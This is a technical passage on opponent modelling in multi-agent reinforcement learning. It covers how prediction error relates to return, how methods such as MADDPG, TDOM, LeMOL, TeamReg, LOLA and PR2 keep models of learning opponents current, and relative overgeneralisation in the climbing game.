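An average can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding the errors that do the most harm. Suppose two warehouse robots meet at a narrow doorway in 2% of their time steps. A wrong prediction there causes a collision with a penalty of 10, while a wrong prediction anywhere else has a penalty of 0.01.

| Model | Accuracy elsewhere | Accuracy at the doorway | Overall accuracy | Average cost per step |
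|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50% | 98.0% | 0.100 |
| B | 90% | 95% | 90.1% | 0.011 |

Model A is right more often, but its mistakes do about nine times as much damage. Log loss and calibration over all the steps would have the same weakness, because so few samples come from the doorway. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about their own accuracy measure in *RevengeBench*. They had language models reconstruct the code of game-playing programs from their behaviour, and scored each reconstruction by the average distance between its actions and the original's. They caution that rare states may matter disproportionately and that a small difference in action can have large effects later.

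The critic can help find such states. For each opponent, the tester feeds every possible next action into the critic, keeping everything else fixed, and records the range of estimates. The tester then reports the model's accuracy separately for the observations with the largest ranges, such as the top 5%. Where the true policy is available, the tester can also compute the exact error in the critic target at those observations, instead of only bounding it by the total variation distance. If the policy is private, the tester can use the opponent's actual action in fresh play in place of the average over its true policy. Each sample is noisy, but the average over many similar observations estimates the bias. This test depends on the critic being roughly right. If the critic has never learned that collisions lower the return, the test will miss the doorway.

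### When better predictions fail to bring better returns

Even errors in decisive states matter only if they change what the ego agent does. In the earlier example, the ego agent chooses between a joint manoeuvre, which earns 10 if the other agent picks action 1, and a solo move that always earns 7.5. It should choose the manoeuvre if it expects action 1 with probability above 0.75. If the true probability is 0.9, a model that predicts 0.76 leads to the right choice. A model that predicts 0.74 is almost as accurate, but it leads the agent to choose the solo move, which lowers its expected reward by 1.5.

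A less accurate model can lead to a higher payoff. Suppose the true probability is 0.76, so the manoeuvre is worth 7.6. A model that estimates 0.74 is off by only 0.02 but makes the agent choose the solo move, worth 7.5. A model that estimates 0.95 is off by 0.19 but makes the agent choose the manoeuvre. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) proves more generally that payoff does not always rise with accuracy in games where players act on predictions of an unknown state. In some of these games, predicting the true state exactly does not give the highest payoff. In a broad class of games, the share of strategies close to a boundary between best replies also grows with the size of the game, so small errors can change the outcome more often.

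Prediction error and return can also rise together during training. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, describes a method that trains teammates to predict one another and to be predictable. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, the error was small at first because the untrained networks produced actions close to zero. Around episode 8,000, the error increased just as the agents began to master the task, so stopping training when predictions were most accurate would have been too early. The thesis attributes the increase to the reward signal becoming stronger relative to the prediction objective.

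### Changing the predictions on purpose

Experiments that alter the predictions and measure the outcome are better evidence than correlations between accuracy and return. Several such experiments exist outside MADDPG. In one, Rahmani and colleagues asked five language models to write programs to beat a fixed opponent in four games. The models had either no information about the opponent, an imperfect reconstruction of its code, or the true code. Every model won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and more often still with the true code. Across 540 tournaments, the models that did worst without information gained the most. The opponents never adapted, so these results provide little evidence about opponents that learn.

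*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) tested how the accuracy of opponent models affects two planning algorithms that choose moves in a real-time strategy game by simulating what will happen next. The opponents were scripted players with different settings, such as how readily they attacked, and the planners assumed scripts that matched them more or less closely. Reasonably accurate models improved results, but badly fitting models could give worse results than no model. One planner did best across opponents when it modelled the opponent as a copy of itself, although an accurate model of a particular script worked better against that script.

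Other studies remove the predictions entirely. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns to simulate its environment and predict teammates' actions. When the method was trained without the predictor, performance often collapsed to zero on StarCraft maps where many units have to coordinate. Performance did not drop in the same way in a game where the main task was tracking a ball, perhaps because the other agent's actions were more of a distraction than a help. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, instead blanked out the predictions only after training, at deployment. The advantage disappeared in most well-trained cases but partly survived where training had been unstable.

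None of these experiments varies the error in MADDPG's inferred policies by set amounts. An experiment could do this fairly simply by replacing the model's distribution $q$ in the critic target with $(1-\delta)q + \delta u$, where $u$ gives every action the same probability. For an opponent that nearly always takes one of five actions, $q$ and $u$ have a total variation distance of about 0.8, so $\delta = 0.25$ adds an error of about 0.2. Testing five values of $\delta$ from 0 to 1, with ten seeds each, would take 50 training runs. The runs at $\delta = 1$ would provide the uniform baseline missing from Lowe and colleagues' test.

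Uniform noise spreads error evenly over all observations, but real models' errors are uneven. A second set of runs could add the same average error only where the critic's range is largest. If these runs do much worse than the uniform-noise runs, the developer should judge the models more by their accuracy on those observations than by their overall accuracy.

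## Keeping the models current while the other agents learn

In MADDPG all the agents keep training, so a model of an opponent's policy will become less accurate over the opponent's next few hundred updates unless the model keeps training too.

### What the centralised critic leaves unsolved

Knowing every agent's action gives the critic stable dynamics, but the return it estimates also depends on what the agents do afterwards:

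$$Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)\right], \qquad a'_j \sim \pi_j(o'_j).$$

When another agent updates its policy, the distributions of $r_i$ and $x'$ for a given state and joint action stay the same, but the distribution of $a'_j$ changes. In the earlier example, the next step is worth 10 if the other agent picks action 1 and 0 otherwise. For the same current state and joint action, that step contributes 8.55 after discounting if the other agent picks action 1 with probability 0.9, but only 4.75 if the probability is 0.5.

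Summaries of the field often skip this distinction. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, states that agents with centralised critics perceive a stationary environment. According to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any learned critic becomes at least partly out of date when policies change, and is biased towards the returns of older policies. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that this bias can make learning unstable, depending on the learning rate and the size of the policy change. A centralised critic should still cope better, according to the same paper, when there are not too many agents, because its training targets vary less.

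MADDPG accounts for changes in the other agents' future behavior by recomputing the critic target at every update, so even an old replay buffer entry gets a target based on recent policies. When learned models replace the true policies, the target is only as up to date as those models.

### How far behind a model falls

Suppose the replay buffer holds a million entries, the size Lowe and colleagues use, and the other agent's probability of picking action 1 rose steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 while the buffer filled. A model trained equally on all the entries gives action 1 its average probability, 0.7. In the example above, the next step then contributes $0.95 \times 7 = 6.65$ to the critic target instead of 8.55, an error of 1.9. Recorded next actions would also contribute 6.65 on average, so the model is no better than the outdated actions it was meant to replace.

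Averaging over a larger batch doesn't help, because the error has the same sign in every entry. Its approximate size is

$$\text{error} \approx \gamma\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})\, d\, A,$$

where $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$ is the range of next-step values, as before, $d$ is the change in its action probability per time step, and $A$ is the average age of the model's information in time steps. Here $d$ is $0.4/1{,}000{,}000$ and $A$ is 500,000, so the model is 0.2 behind.

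The target copy of the model adds its own delay of about 10,000 time steps. At this slow rate of change, the copy is only 0.004 further behind, which adds 0.04 to the critic's error. But policies can change much faster. If the same rise took 20,000 time steps, or 200 updates, the copy would finish about 0.17 behind. The critic target would be off by about 1.6 even if the trained model were perfect. Standard MADDPG, which uses the true target actors, would have the same error. Doubling $\tau$ to 0.02 would reduce the error to about 0.9 but make the critic's target less stable.

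### What the delay looks like in training

One sign of a delayed model is a return that stays flat and then rises late. Suppose the ego agent again has a solo move worth 7.5. It should give this up for the situation worth up to 10 once the probability of action 1 passes 0.75. This happens 625,000 time steps after the rise begins. If the other agent stays at 0.9 after the rise, the whole-buffer model does not reach 0.75 until about 1,134,000 time steps after the rise begins. With 25-step episodes, the ego agent therefore switches about 20,000 episodes late.

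In competitive games, the return may rise and fall repeatedly as each side learns to respond to behaviour that the other is already abandoning. Lowe and colleagues plot such oscillations for covert communication, in which two agents try to exchange a message that a third cannot read. But oscillation alone doesn't show that a model is out of date. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* includes an experiment on matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. Learners that computed exact gradients from each other's true policies still failed to settle on the equilibrium of playing heads half the time. They had no model that could be out of date, so the oscillation came from the way they learned.

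The model's own loss is a more direct test of delay when compared with the loss of a model fitted only to the newest entries. In the example, the whole-buffer model has an average log loss of 0.61 on the whole buffer and 0.44 on the newest entries, where the loss is lower because the other agent has become more predictable. A model fitted only to the newest entries would have a loss of about 0.33 on them, and the gap of 0.11 is due to the delay. A simpler check is to compare the model's average predicted probability for each action with how often the opponent took that action in the newest entries. A gap that keeps the same sign for many updates suggests a delay.

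### Using newer data

Lowe and colleagues train each approximate policy on the newest samples in the buffer, and the LOLA experiments with fitted opponent models also use the most recent data. Training on recent data nearly removes the delay but leaves few examples of each kind of observation. The table assumes that the relevant observation occurs once in every 100 entries, that the model learns only from those cases, and that the other agent's probability changes at the slow rate above.

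| Data for the model | Average age in time steps | Critic error from delay | Typical critic error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole buffer | 500,000 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Recency-weighted draws, $p = 10^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Newest 50,000 entries | 25,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Newest 1,024 entries | 512 | 0.002 | 0.9 |

If a fraction $f$ of entries contains the observation and $q$ is the probability of the action, the window that minimises the combined squared error has about

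$$W = \left(\frac{2q(1-q)}{f d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

entries. In the example, this is about 48,000. If the other agent changed 50 times faster, it would be about 3,600. So the best window shrinks as the opponent learns faster, but less than proportionally.

A neural network is less limited than the last row suggests, because it generalizes across similar observations and, with only one gradient step per update, retains some of what it learned from earlier batches. But training only on the newest data has another drawback. The critic's batch comes from the whole buffer, so the learner also queries the model on observations that the agents no longer encounter. For those observations, the model may have forgotten how the opponent behaves or never have learned its current behaviour.

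In recency-weighted replay, the learner draws new entries more often but still draws some old ones. Walden and colleagues draw the $k$th newest entry with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, where $p = 10^{-5}$, so half of the draws come from about the newest 69,000 entries once the buffer is large. They use this to train the actor and critic, but a learner could draw data for inferring other agents' policies in the same way.

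One can also weight an old entry by the probability that the other agent would take the recorded action now, divided by the probability when it was recorded. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses this method, called importance sampling, for agents that learn independently. Suppose the other agent chose evenly between two actions when an entry was recorded, and now takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. The entry gets a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ if it records action 1, and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ if it records action 2. The weighted entries then reflect the current frequencies. But the weights require the current probabilities, which the inferring policy is being trained to estimate, so importance sampling cannot solve the problem of fitting the model.

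### Walden and colleagues' predator–prey experiment

Walden and colleagues compared standard MADDPG with two variants, one using the recency-weighted replay above and one adding a network that infers the other agents' actions. In their test game, a team of predators chases one prey, and each agent can move in four directions or stay still. They first trained predators and prey together with standard MADDPG, then froze the prey's policy and trained new predators against it with each version. Training lasted 30,000 episodes of 25 steps, which exactly fills their buffer of 750,000 entries, so the buffer never dropped the 2,000 episodes of random play from the start.

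The action-inference network estimates past actions from two successive observations. Walden and colleagues train it in advance on simulated play, such as episodes of random actions, and then freeze it. It doesn't become outdated when the predators' policies change during training, because an action moves an agent in the same way whichever policy chose it, but it could still be inaccurate on movements that were rare in its training data.

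The network can't replace an inferred policy in the critic target, because the target needs the other agents' next actions. In the pseudocode, those actions still come from the other agents' true target actors. The paper's introduction describes the network's estimates as an input to the critic, but in the pseudocode they are an input to the actor instead. Action inference therefore helps an agent interpret what has just happened, but it doesn't test whether a learned model can track a changing policy.

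The predators with action inference led from early in training and improved more steadily than the others. Those with recency-weighted replay did about as well as standard MADDPG at first, then caught up with the action-inference predators and may have overtaken them late in training. Standard MADDPG generally did worst. Walden and colleagues show these results as curves, mainly a moving average over 600 episodes, and do not give final scores.

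The improvement from recency weighting probably came late because the weighting has more effect as the buffer fills. At episode 3,600, random play still makes up 56% of the buffer. If the learner draws only from the filled part of the buffer, the weighting still leaves random play at 44% of a batch. Walden and colleagues tried only one value of $p$, and a larger value might have helped sooner.

With only one monitored run of each method, the ranking could be due to chance. The argument that the methods differ is based on their ranking by highest episode reward so far, which stayed the same. But a running maximum never falls, and new records become rarer over time. If all three runs drew their episode rewards independently from the same distribution, the run leading halfway through would still lead at the end two times out of three.

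Freezing the prey also made the problem easier, because it turned a mixed game into a cooperative one in which only the other predators changed. A learning prey would try to escape the predators' latest tactics, and the experiment did not test whether either method would help in that case.

### Assuming that opponents improve

Tian, Kladny and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model*, start from the assumption that every agent is trying to improve its own return. Their method, TDOM, trains the opponent model to pick actions that the opponent's critic rates highly, instead of training it to reproduce recorded actions. In simplified form, the model's parameters $\psi$ change by

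$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\, \nabla_\psi\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_j(s, a_i, \hat a_j) - \alpha \log \hat\pi_j(\hat a_j \mid s)\right],$$

where $\hat a_j$ is an action sampled from the model $\hat\pi_j$ of opponent $j$, $Q_j$ is the opponent's critic, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets the strength of an entropy bonus. The update imitates the opponent's own learning step, so the model can move before the new behaviour appears in the buffer.

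This requires much more information than ordinary fitting, because the ego agent needs a critic for each opponent and therefore each opponent's rewards. Tian and colleagues point out that these rewards are easy to obtain in a fully cooperative game, where all agents share the same reward, and in a zero-sum game, where the ego agent can infer them from its own. They also assume that every agent sees the full state.

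The method can fail if the ego agent models several opponents with one objective that adds up their critics' values. When two agents' interests conflict, as with a predator and its prey, an action that raises one agent's value lowers the other's. Tian and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game the values can cancel, leaving only entropy terms in the objective. They avoid this by evaluating each opponent's predicted action with that opponent's own critic and taking the other actions from the replay buffer.

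If the opponent doesn't learn, the assumption is harmful. Suppose a scripted opponent picks each of two actions half the time, although action 1 would earn it 2 more points. With $\alpha = 1$, the value Tian and colleagues use, a discrete version of the model would settle at a probability of $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$ for action 1, instead of the true 0.5. The loss doesn't reward matching the opponent's recorded actions, so it would not correct this error.

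Tian and colleagues compared their full algorithm, TDOM-AC, with two earlier opponent-modelling methods, ROMMEO and PR2. In cooperative navigation, where three agents try to cover three landmarks, TDOM-AC learned faster, reached a higher reward and predicted the other agents' actions more accurately. In predator–prey, Tian and colleagues tested prey trained with each method against predators trained with each method. The score is the prey's reward minus the predators', rescaled, so a higher score is better for the prey.

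| Method | Average score of its prey (higher is better) | Average score against its predators (lower is better) | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDOM-AC | 0.989 | 0.547 | 0.068 |
| ROMMEO | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.089 |
| PR2 | 0.345 | 0.764 | 0.436 |

The running times come from a simpler game with two agents. TDOM-AC's predators did best against every type of prey, so their average does not depend on one favourable match. But within each training run all the agents learned with the same method, so the assumption that opponents improve was realistic. The experiments did not include scripted opponents or the version of MADDPG that infers other agents' policies.

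### Modelling how an opponent learns

LeMOL, the method of Davies and colleagues, learns from data how an opponent tends to change, instead of assuming that it improves. After each episode, a recurrent network (one that carries information forward in an internal memory) compresses the ego agent's observations, actions and rewards, together with the opponent's actions, into a summary $e_k$. A second recurrent network then updates its representation of the opponent:

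$$h_k = f(e_k, h_{k-1}).$$

To predict an action in the next episode, the model combines $h_k$ with a memory of that episode so far. The representation is at most one episode out of date, provided the network has learned to interpret the changes.

Learning this takes a lot of data. Davies and colleagues let the ego agent and its opponent train to convergence several times, with each run lasting 61,024 episodes, or about 1.5 million time steps, and the model learns from these complete histories. This is practical in a simulator, but a real-world rival won't repeatedly restart from scratch. In a first encounter, the model also has no past run to learn from.

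In the two-player game Keep-Away, the full model predicted the opponent's actions more accurately and more stably than a version without the part that tracks learning across episodes. The two versions differ only in that part, so the result supports the main idea of the method. In every experiment, though, the opponent learned by MADDPG with the same settings. Davies and colleagues describe their approach as independent of the opponent's learning method, but they did not test whether a model trained on one kind of learner could track another.

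LeMOL needs only the opponent's actions, not its observations, rewards or parameters. It assumes that the opponent keeps its policy fixed within each episode and updates it once between episodes.

### Several policies for each agent

Lowe and colleagues propose policy ensembles to make the ego agent less dependent on its opponents' latest behaviour. An agent with an ensemble picks one of its sub-policies at random for each episode, and each sub-policy has its own replay buffer. An agent then has to do well against several versions of each opponent, which discourages it from exploiting the weaknesses of just one.

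Lowe and colleagues compared ensembles of three sub-policies, or two in predator–prey, with single policies over 1,000 trials. In keep-away, an adversary with an ensemble occupied the goal for 8.35 frames on average against agents with single policies, compared with 7.94 for an adversary with a single policy. In physical deception, the figures were 5.55 and 4.25. In predator–prey, where the adversary was the prey, its ensemble reduced collisions from 0.201 to 0.125. Ensembles helped the cooperating agents much less. In physical deception, for example, they reduced the adversary's time at the goal from 4.25 to 4.10 frames. The paper gives no standard errors, so the smaller differences may be noise.

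Ensembles make an agent more robust, but they don't keep its models of the other agents current. An inferring policy learns the average of an opponent's sub-policies, so if those sub-policies change in unrelated ways, some of the changes cancel out. If they shift steadily in the same direction, as in the rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the average shifts too.

### Training teammates to be predictable

Teammates can also make modelling easier by changing their own behaviour. Roy, Barde and colleagues, in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose TeamReg, which gives each actor extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from its own observation. Agent $i$ maximises

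$$J_i + \lambda_1 \sum_j J^{i,j} + \lambda_2 \sum_j J^{j,i},$$

where $J_i$ is the usual MADDPG objective, $J^{i,j}$ rewards agent $i$ for predicting agent $j$ accurately, and $J^{j,i}$ rewards it for acting as agent $j$ predicts. The last term pulls an agent's policy towards its teammates' predictions, so the gap can close from both sides.

Roy and colleagues tested TeamReg on four tasks with sparse rewards. In Spread, agents cover landmarks. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring deflect a ball towards a target. In Compromise, two linked agents each try to reach their own landmark, and in Chase, two agents pursue a scripted prey. The table gives the mean return over ten seeds, with standard errors. The middle version sets $\lambda_2 = 0$, which leaves only the prediction term.

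| Task | MADDPG | With prediction only | With TeamReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 |
| Compromise | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 |
| Chase | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 |

The improvement in Spread is clear, at about four times its standard error. Roy and colleagues also call the improvement in Bounce significant, but it is smaller than its standard error. TeamReg did not help in a football game with discrete actions, where its average return was 0.006 and MADDPG's was 0.004.

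TeamReg halved the return in Compromise, the only task in which the agents compete. An appendix to *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to one agent becoming much stronger than the other. Because the weaker agent does not resist, the stronger one learns to go for its own landmark without compromising. Once the weaker agent learns the task, the stronger agent's return falls sharply. The stronger agent had adapted too closely to a partner that later changed, and TeamReg, which trains partners to be predictable, did not prevent this.

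### Anticipating the opponent's next update

An ego agent can also take into account that its own behaviour affects what the opponent learns next. LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, does this by maximising the return the ego agent would get after the opponent's next learning step. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two agents' expected returns, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their policy parameters, and $\eta$ the opponent's step size. The ego agent, agent 1, follows

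$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how the opponent's learning step would change if the ego agent changed its policy, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much that change in the opponent's step would benefit the ego agent.

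For a simple example, let each parameter be the amount an agent contributes to a joint project, with

$$V_1 = 3\theta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2, \qquad V_2 = \theta_1\theta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2 .$$

The opponent does best by matching the ego agent's contribution. If the ego agent is an ordinary learner, its gradient is $-\theta_1$, so it stops contributing, the opponent does the same, and both get 0. With $\eta = 0.5$, LOLA's gradient is $-\theta_1 + 0.5 \times 3 \times 1$, which is zero at $\theta_1 = 1.5$. The ego agent settles on that contribution, the opponent matches it, and the ego agent earns about 3.4.

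*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* tests LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. Averaged over ten runs, LOLA agents took about 80% of their coins in their own colour when they had access to each other's true parameters, and about 60% when they inferred each other's policies from recorded play. If ordinary learners take half their coins in their own colour, agents using inferred policies kept about a third of the improvement over ordinary learners.

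LOLA depends more on model quality than MADDPG's critic target does, because it must predict both the opponent's current actions and how a gradient step would change the opponent's policy. Two networks can produce the same actions but respond differently to the same gradient step, for example if one has larger weights in an early layer and smaller ones in a later layer. In the example above, if the fitted model had understated the opponent's response by half, the ego agent would have contributed only 0.75 and earned about 2.0.

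LOLA also assumes that the opponent learns by ordinary gradient steps. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes LOLA inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent. The ego agent must also assume a learning rate for the opponent, which may be wrong. LOLA can still work when the opponent learns differently. In a tournament on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it earned the highest average return against several other learning algorithms, though that version used exact gradients and did not have to fit a model.

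The LOLA paper derives its rule for two agents and notes that the derivation extends to more, but all its experiments involve two. Advantage Alignment, a later method, avoids differentiating through the opponent's update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the ego agent as adjusting its estimate of how good an action is by how much that action benefits the others, weighted by how well the ego agent has done so far. The method works with more than two agents and with partial observations, but it must estimate how good each action is for each other agent, which requires some knowledge of their rewards.

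### What each method requires

The table lists the information each method needs about the other agents and its main assumption about their behaviour.

| Method | Information needed | Main assumption | Agents in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring policies on newest samples | Observations and actions | Behaviour changes little within the window | Two |
| Recency-weighted replay | Same as ordinary replay | Newer entries are more relevant | A team of predators and a frozen prey |
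| Pre-trained action inference | Observations that reveal the effects of actions | Actions keep having the same effects | A team of predators and a frozen prey |
| TDOM | Full state, actions and rewards | Opponents improve their own returns | Up to four |
| LeMOL | Visible actions and complete past learning runs | The opponent learns in a similar way each time | Two |
| Policy ensembles | Same as ordinary MADDPG | Training opponents resemble later ones | Two or more |
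| TeamReg | Control over teammates' training | Being predictable does not harm the team | Two or three |
| LOLA with a fitted model | Full state, actions and rewards | The opponent takes ordinary gradient steps | Two |

None of these methods is mathematically limited to two agents, but the evidence for LeMOL and for LOLA with fitted models comes only from two-player games. With more opponents, LeMOL would have to track several learning processes that affect one another, and LOLA would have to estimate how each opponent responds to the ego agent.

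Most developers who already learn models of other agents' policies should first adjust the age of the training data, because this requires no new information and no assumption about how the opponents learn. They can then check the models against the newest data to see whether they still lag behind the opponents' current policies. If they do, and the simulator provides every agent's rewards, developers could add TDOM's update to the usual loss. Recorded actions would then correct the model when an opponent stops improving, although Tian and colleagues did not test this combination.

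## When the agents' actions depend on one another

Even an accurate, up-to-date inferring policy can lead the ego agent to a poor choice, because it predicts what another agent does now, not what that agent would learn to do if the ego agent behaved differently. This matters most in cooperative games where the agents have to change together to reach the best outcome.

### What separate models leave out

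An ego agent with one model per opponent treats the joint action as a product of independent choices:

$$\pi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s) = \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ again stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a non-correlated factorisation and count both MADDPG and LOLA among the methods that rely on it. For a single time step it is often exactly right. Agents that act at the same moment cannot react to each other's choices, so if the ego agent knows everything they observe, its own action carries no further information about theirs.

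Multiplying the separate models' predictions gives the wrong joint probabilities when the agents' choices are linked by a signal that the models don't receive. Suppose two rivals agree by radio to use the same door, and choose each of two doors half the time. Each model can have a KL divergence of zero from its rival's policy, yet together the models predict that the rivals will use different doors half the time, which never happens. If the next step is worth 10 to the ego agent when the rivals use different doors and 0 otherwise, the models give it an expected value of 5 instead of 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the critic target is then too high by $0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$.

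Agents' choices can also become correlated through learning. Claus and Boutilier note in a footnote that this can happen as agents update their beliefs about one another, without any agent being aware of it, especially if the agents ignore how often particular joint actions occur.

The product also has no term for the ego agent's influence on the others. When the ego agent compares two of its own actions, it uses the same prediction of $a_{-i}$ for both, even if a partner would soon adapt to either one.

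### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how much reward agents can lose this way. Two agents each pick A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the same reward. The last column gives the ego agent's average reward against a partner that picks each action a third of the time.

| Ego agent's action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
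| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

A perfect model of this partner gives each action a probability of one third, so the ego agent's best reply is C. The best joint action, A with A, earns a reward of 11, but if the ego agent tries A on its own, the partner will play B a third of the time and the ego agent will lose 30.

Suppose the partner plays A with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between B and C. The ego agent's expected payoff is then $11p - 15(1-p)$ for A and $2.5(1-p)$ for C. These are equal at $p = 17.5/28.5 \approx 0.61$, where B is worse than both, so A is the best choice only when $p$ is above about 0.61. The threshold drops to 0.31 if the partner never plays B and rises to 0.73 if it never plays C. If both agents start by picking evenly, the partner has no reason to play A more often, because its average payoffs are −6.3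 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C.

So both agents begin with C. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the learners almost always started there and reached B with B in two steps. One agent switched after finding that B against C gives a reward of 6 instead of 5, and the other then switched after finding that B against B gives 7. B with B is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. An agent that tries A while the other plays B gets −30, so both keep playing B.

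More data does not solve the problem. Suppose both agents played A in half of the buffer's entries and both played B in the other half. Separate models give the partner's A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so the ego agent's expected payoff is −9.5 for A, −11.5 for B and 0 for C. The ego agent picks C, which neither agent has played, although every recorded A earned 11 and every recorded B earned 7. A model that also takes the ego agent's action as input would predict that the partner always plays A when the ego agent does. But the agents matched because they switched actions at the same time, so this correlation doesn't mean that the partner reacts to the ego agent. If the ego agent plays A while the partner is still playing B, it gets −30.

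### Relative overgeneralisation

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse one do better against arbitrary partner actions. Large penalties make it more severe, but it can occur without them. In Wei and Luke's example, both agents get 10 if they both choose A and 0 if only one does. They get 5 if both choose B, 7 if both choose C, and 6 if one chooses B and the other C. Against a partner that picks each action equally often, the average reward is 3.3 for A, 3.7 for B and 4.3 for C, so both agents drift towards C.

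Wei and Luke add that this problem arises only when each agent has at least three actions, which may be why it rarely shows up in small test problems. With two actions each and a shared reward, averaging cannot lead both agents to prefer the worse action. Let the best joint action have reward $w$, the one where both agents switch actions have reward $z$, and the two where only one agent switches have rewards $x$ and $y$. For both agents to prefer the worse action, we would need $w + x < y + z$ and $w + y < x + z$. Adding these gives $w < z$, which contradicts the assumption that $w$ is the highest reward.

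An obvious remedy is to rate each action by the best reward it has earned instead of the average. Claus and Boutilier tried this in a second game, where two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and mixing up the two best ones gives −10. Using only the best reward did poorly because it gave the agents no way to settle on one of the two best options. Giving equal weight to the best reward and the expected reward led to a best outcome every time. In the climbing game, though, equal weights would still favour C, with a rating of 3.3 against 2.3 for A. For A to be rated higher, the best reward would need a weight above 0.57.

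Wei and Luke explain that optimism also causes trouble when rewards are random, because the highest reward an agent has seen may just be luck. Their method starts with near-maximum ratings and moves towards averages as the partners become more competent. It works without seeing the other agents' actions, whereas an agent with a centralised critic can use the value of every joint action to predict how more competent partners would act.

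A developer can test for this problem by using the same critic to search for a joint action that it rates above the current one, even though no agent could improve the rating by changing its action alone. For two agents with five actions each, this takes 25 evaluations per situation. The critic's ratings are unreliable for joint actions unlike those in its training data.

### PR2: a predicted response to each action

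Wen and colleagues' method, PR2 (probabilistic recursive reasoning), replaces the independent product with

$$\pi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s) = \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s, a_i).$$

Any joint distribution can be written in this form. The ego agent rates each of its actions by averaging the critic's estimates over the responses it expects to that action, so it can predict different responses to A and C.

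The ego agent does not know the response distribution and learns an approximation, $\rho(a_{-i} \mid s, a_i)$. It does not use the supervised loss of ordinary inferring policies. Instead, Wen and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the member closest to a target in KL divergence. The target here makes a sequence of play exponentially more likely the more reward it brings the ego agent. Getting close to this target amounts to maximising the ego agent's reward plus an entropy bonus, and the solution is

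$$\rho(a_{-i} \mid s, a_i) = \frac{\exp Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})}{\sum_{b} \exp Q_i(s, a_i, b)},$$

where $b$ runs over all the actions the others could take.

In the climbing game, suppose the critic has learned the payoffs. If the ego agent plays A, PR2 predicts that the partner will play A with probability 0.99998, so playing A is worth 11.0. If the ego agent plays B, PR2 predicts that the partner will play B with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.27, so playing B is worth 6.7. Playing C is worth 4.9. The ego agent therefore picks A, regardless of how the partner has been behaving.

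The recorded actions of the other agents affect this prediction only through the critic's training. PR2 predicts the response that would be best for the ego agent, with some randomness, rather than the response the partner has been giving. With a shared reward, the partner should eventually learn this response. Until it does, the prediction is wrong, and an ego agent that plays A against a partner that chooses its actions with equal probability earns −6.3 on average instead of 11. For small games, Wen and colleagues also suggest estimating the response by counting what the partner did each time the ego agent took a given action. This bases the prediction on observed actions but can lead to the mistake in the half-and-half buffer example.

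The actor-critic version, PR2-AC, changes MADDPG's training loop in several places:

1. For the critic target, the ego agent's target actor picks a next action. The learner samples several responses to it from $\rho$ and averages the target critic's estimates.
2. The actor climbs the critic's average over responses sampled for its current action, where MADDPG would use the others' recorded actions.
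3. The learner updates $\rho$ from the critic.

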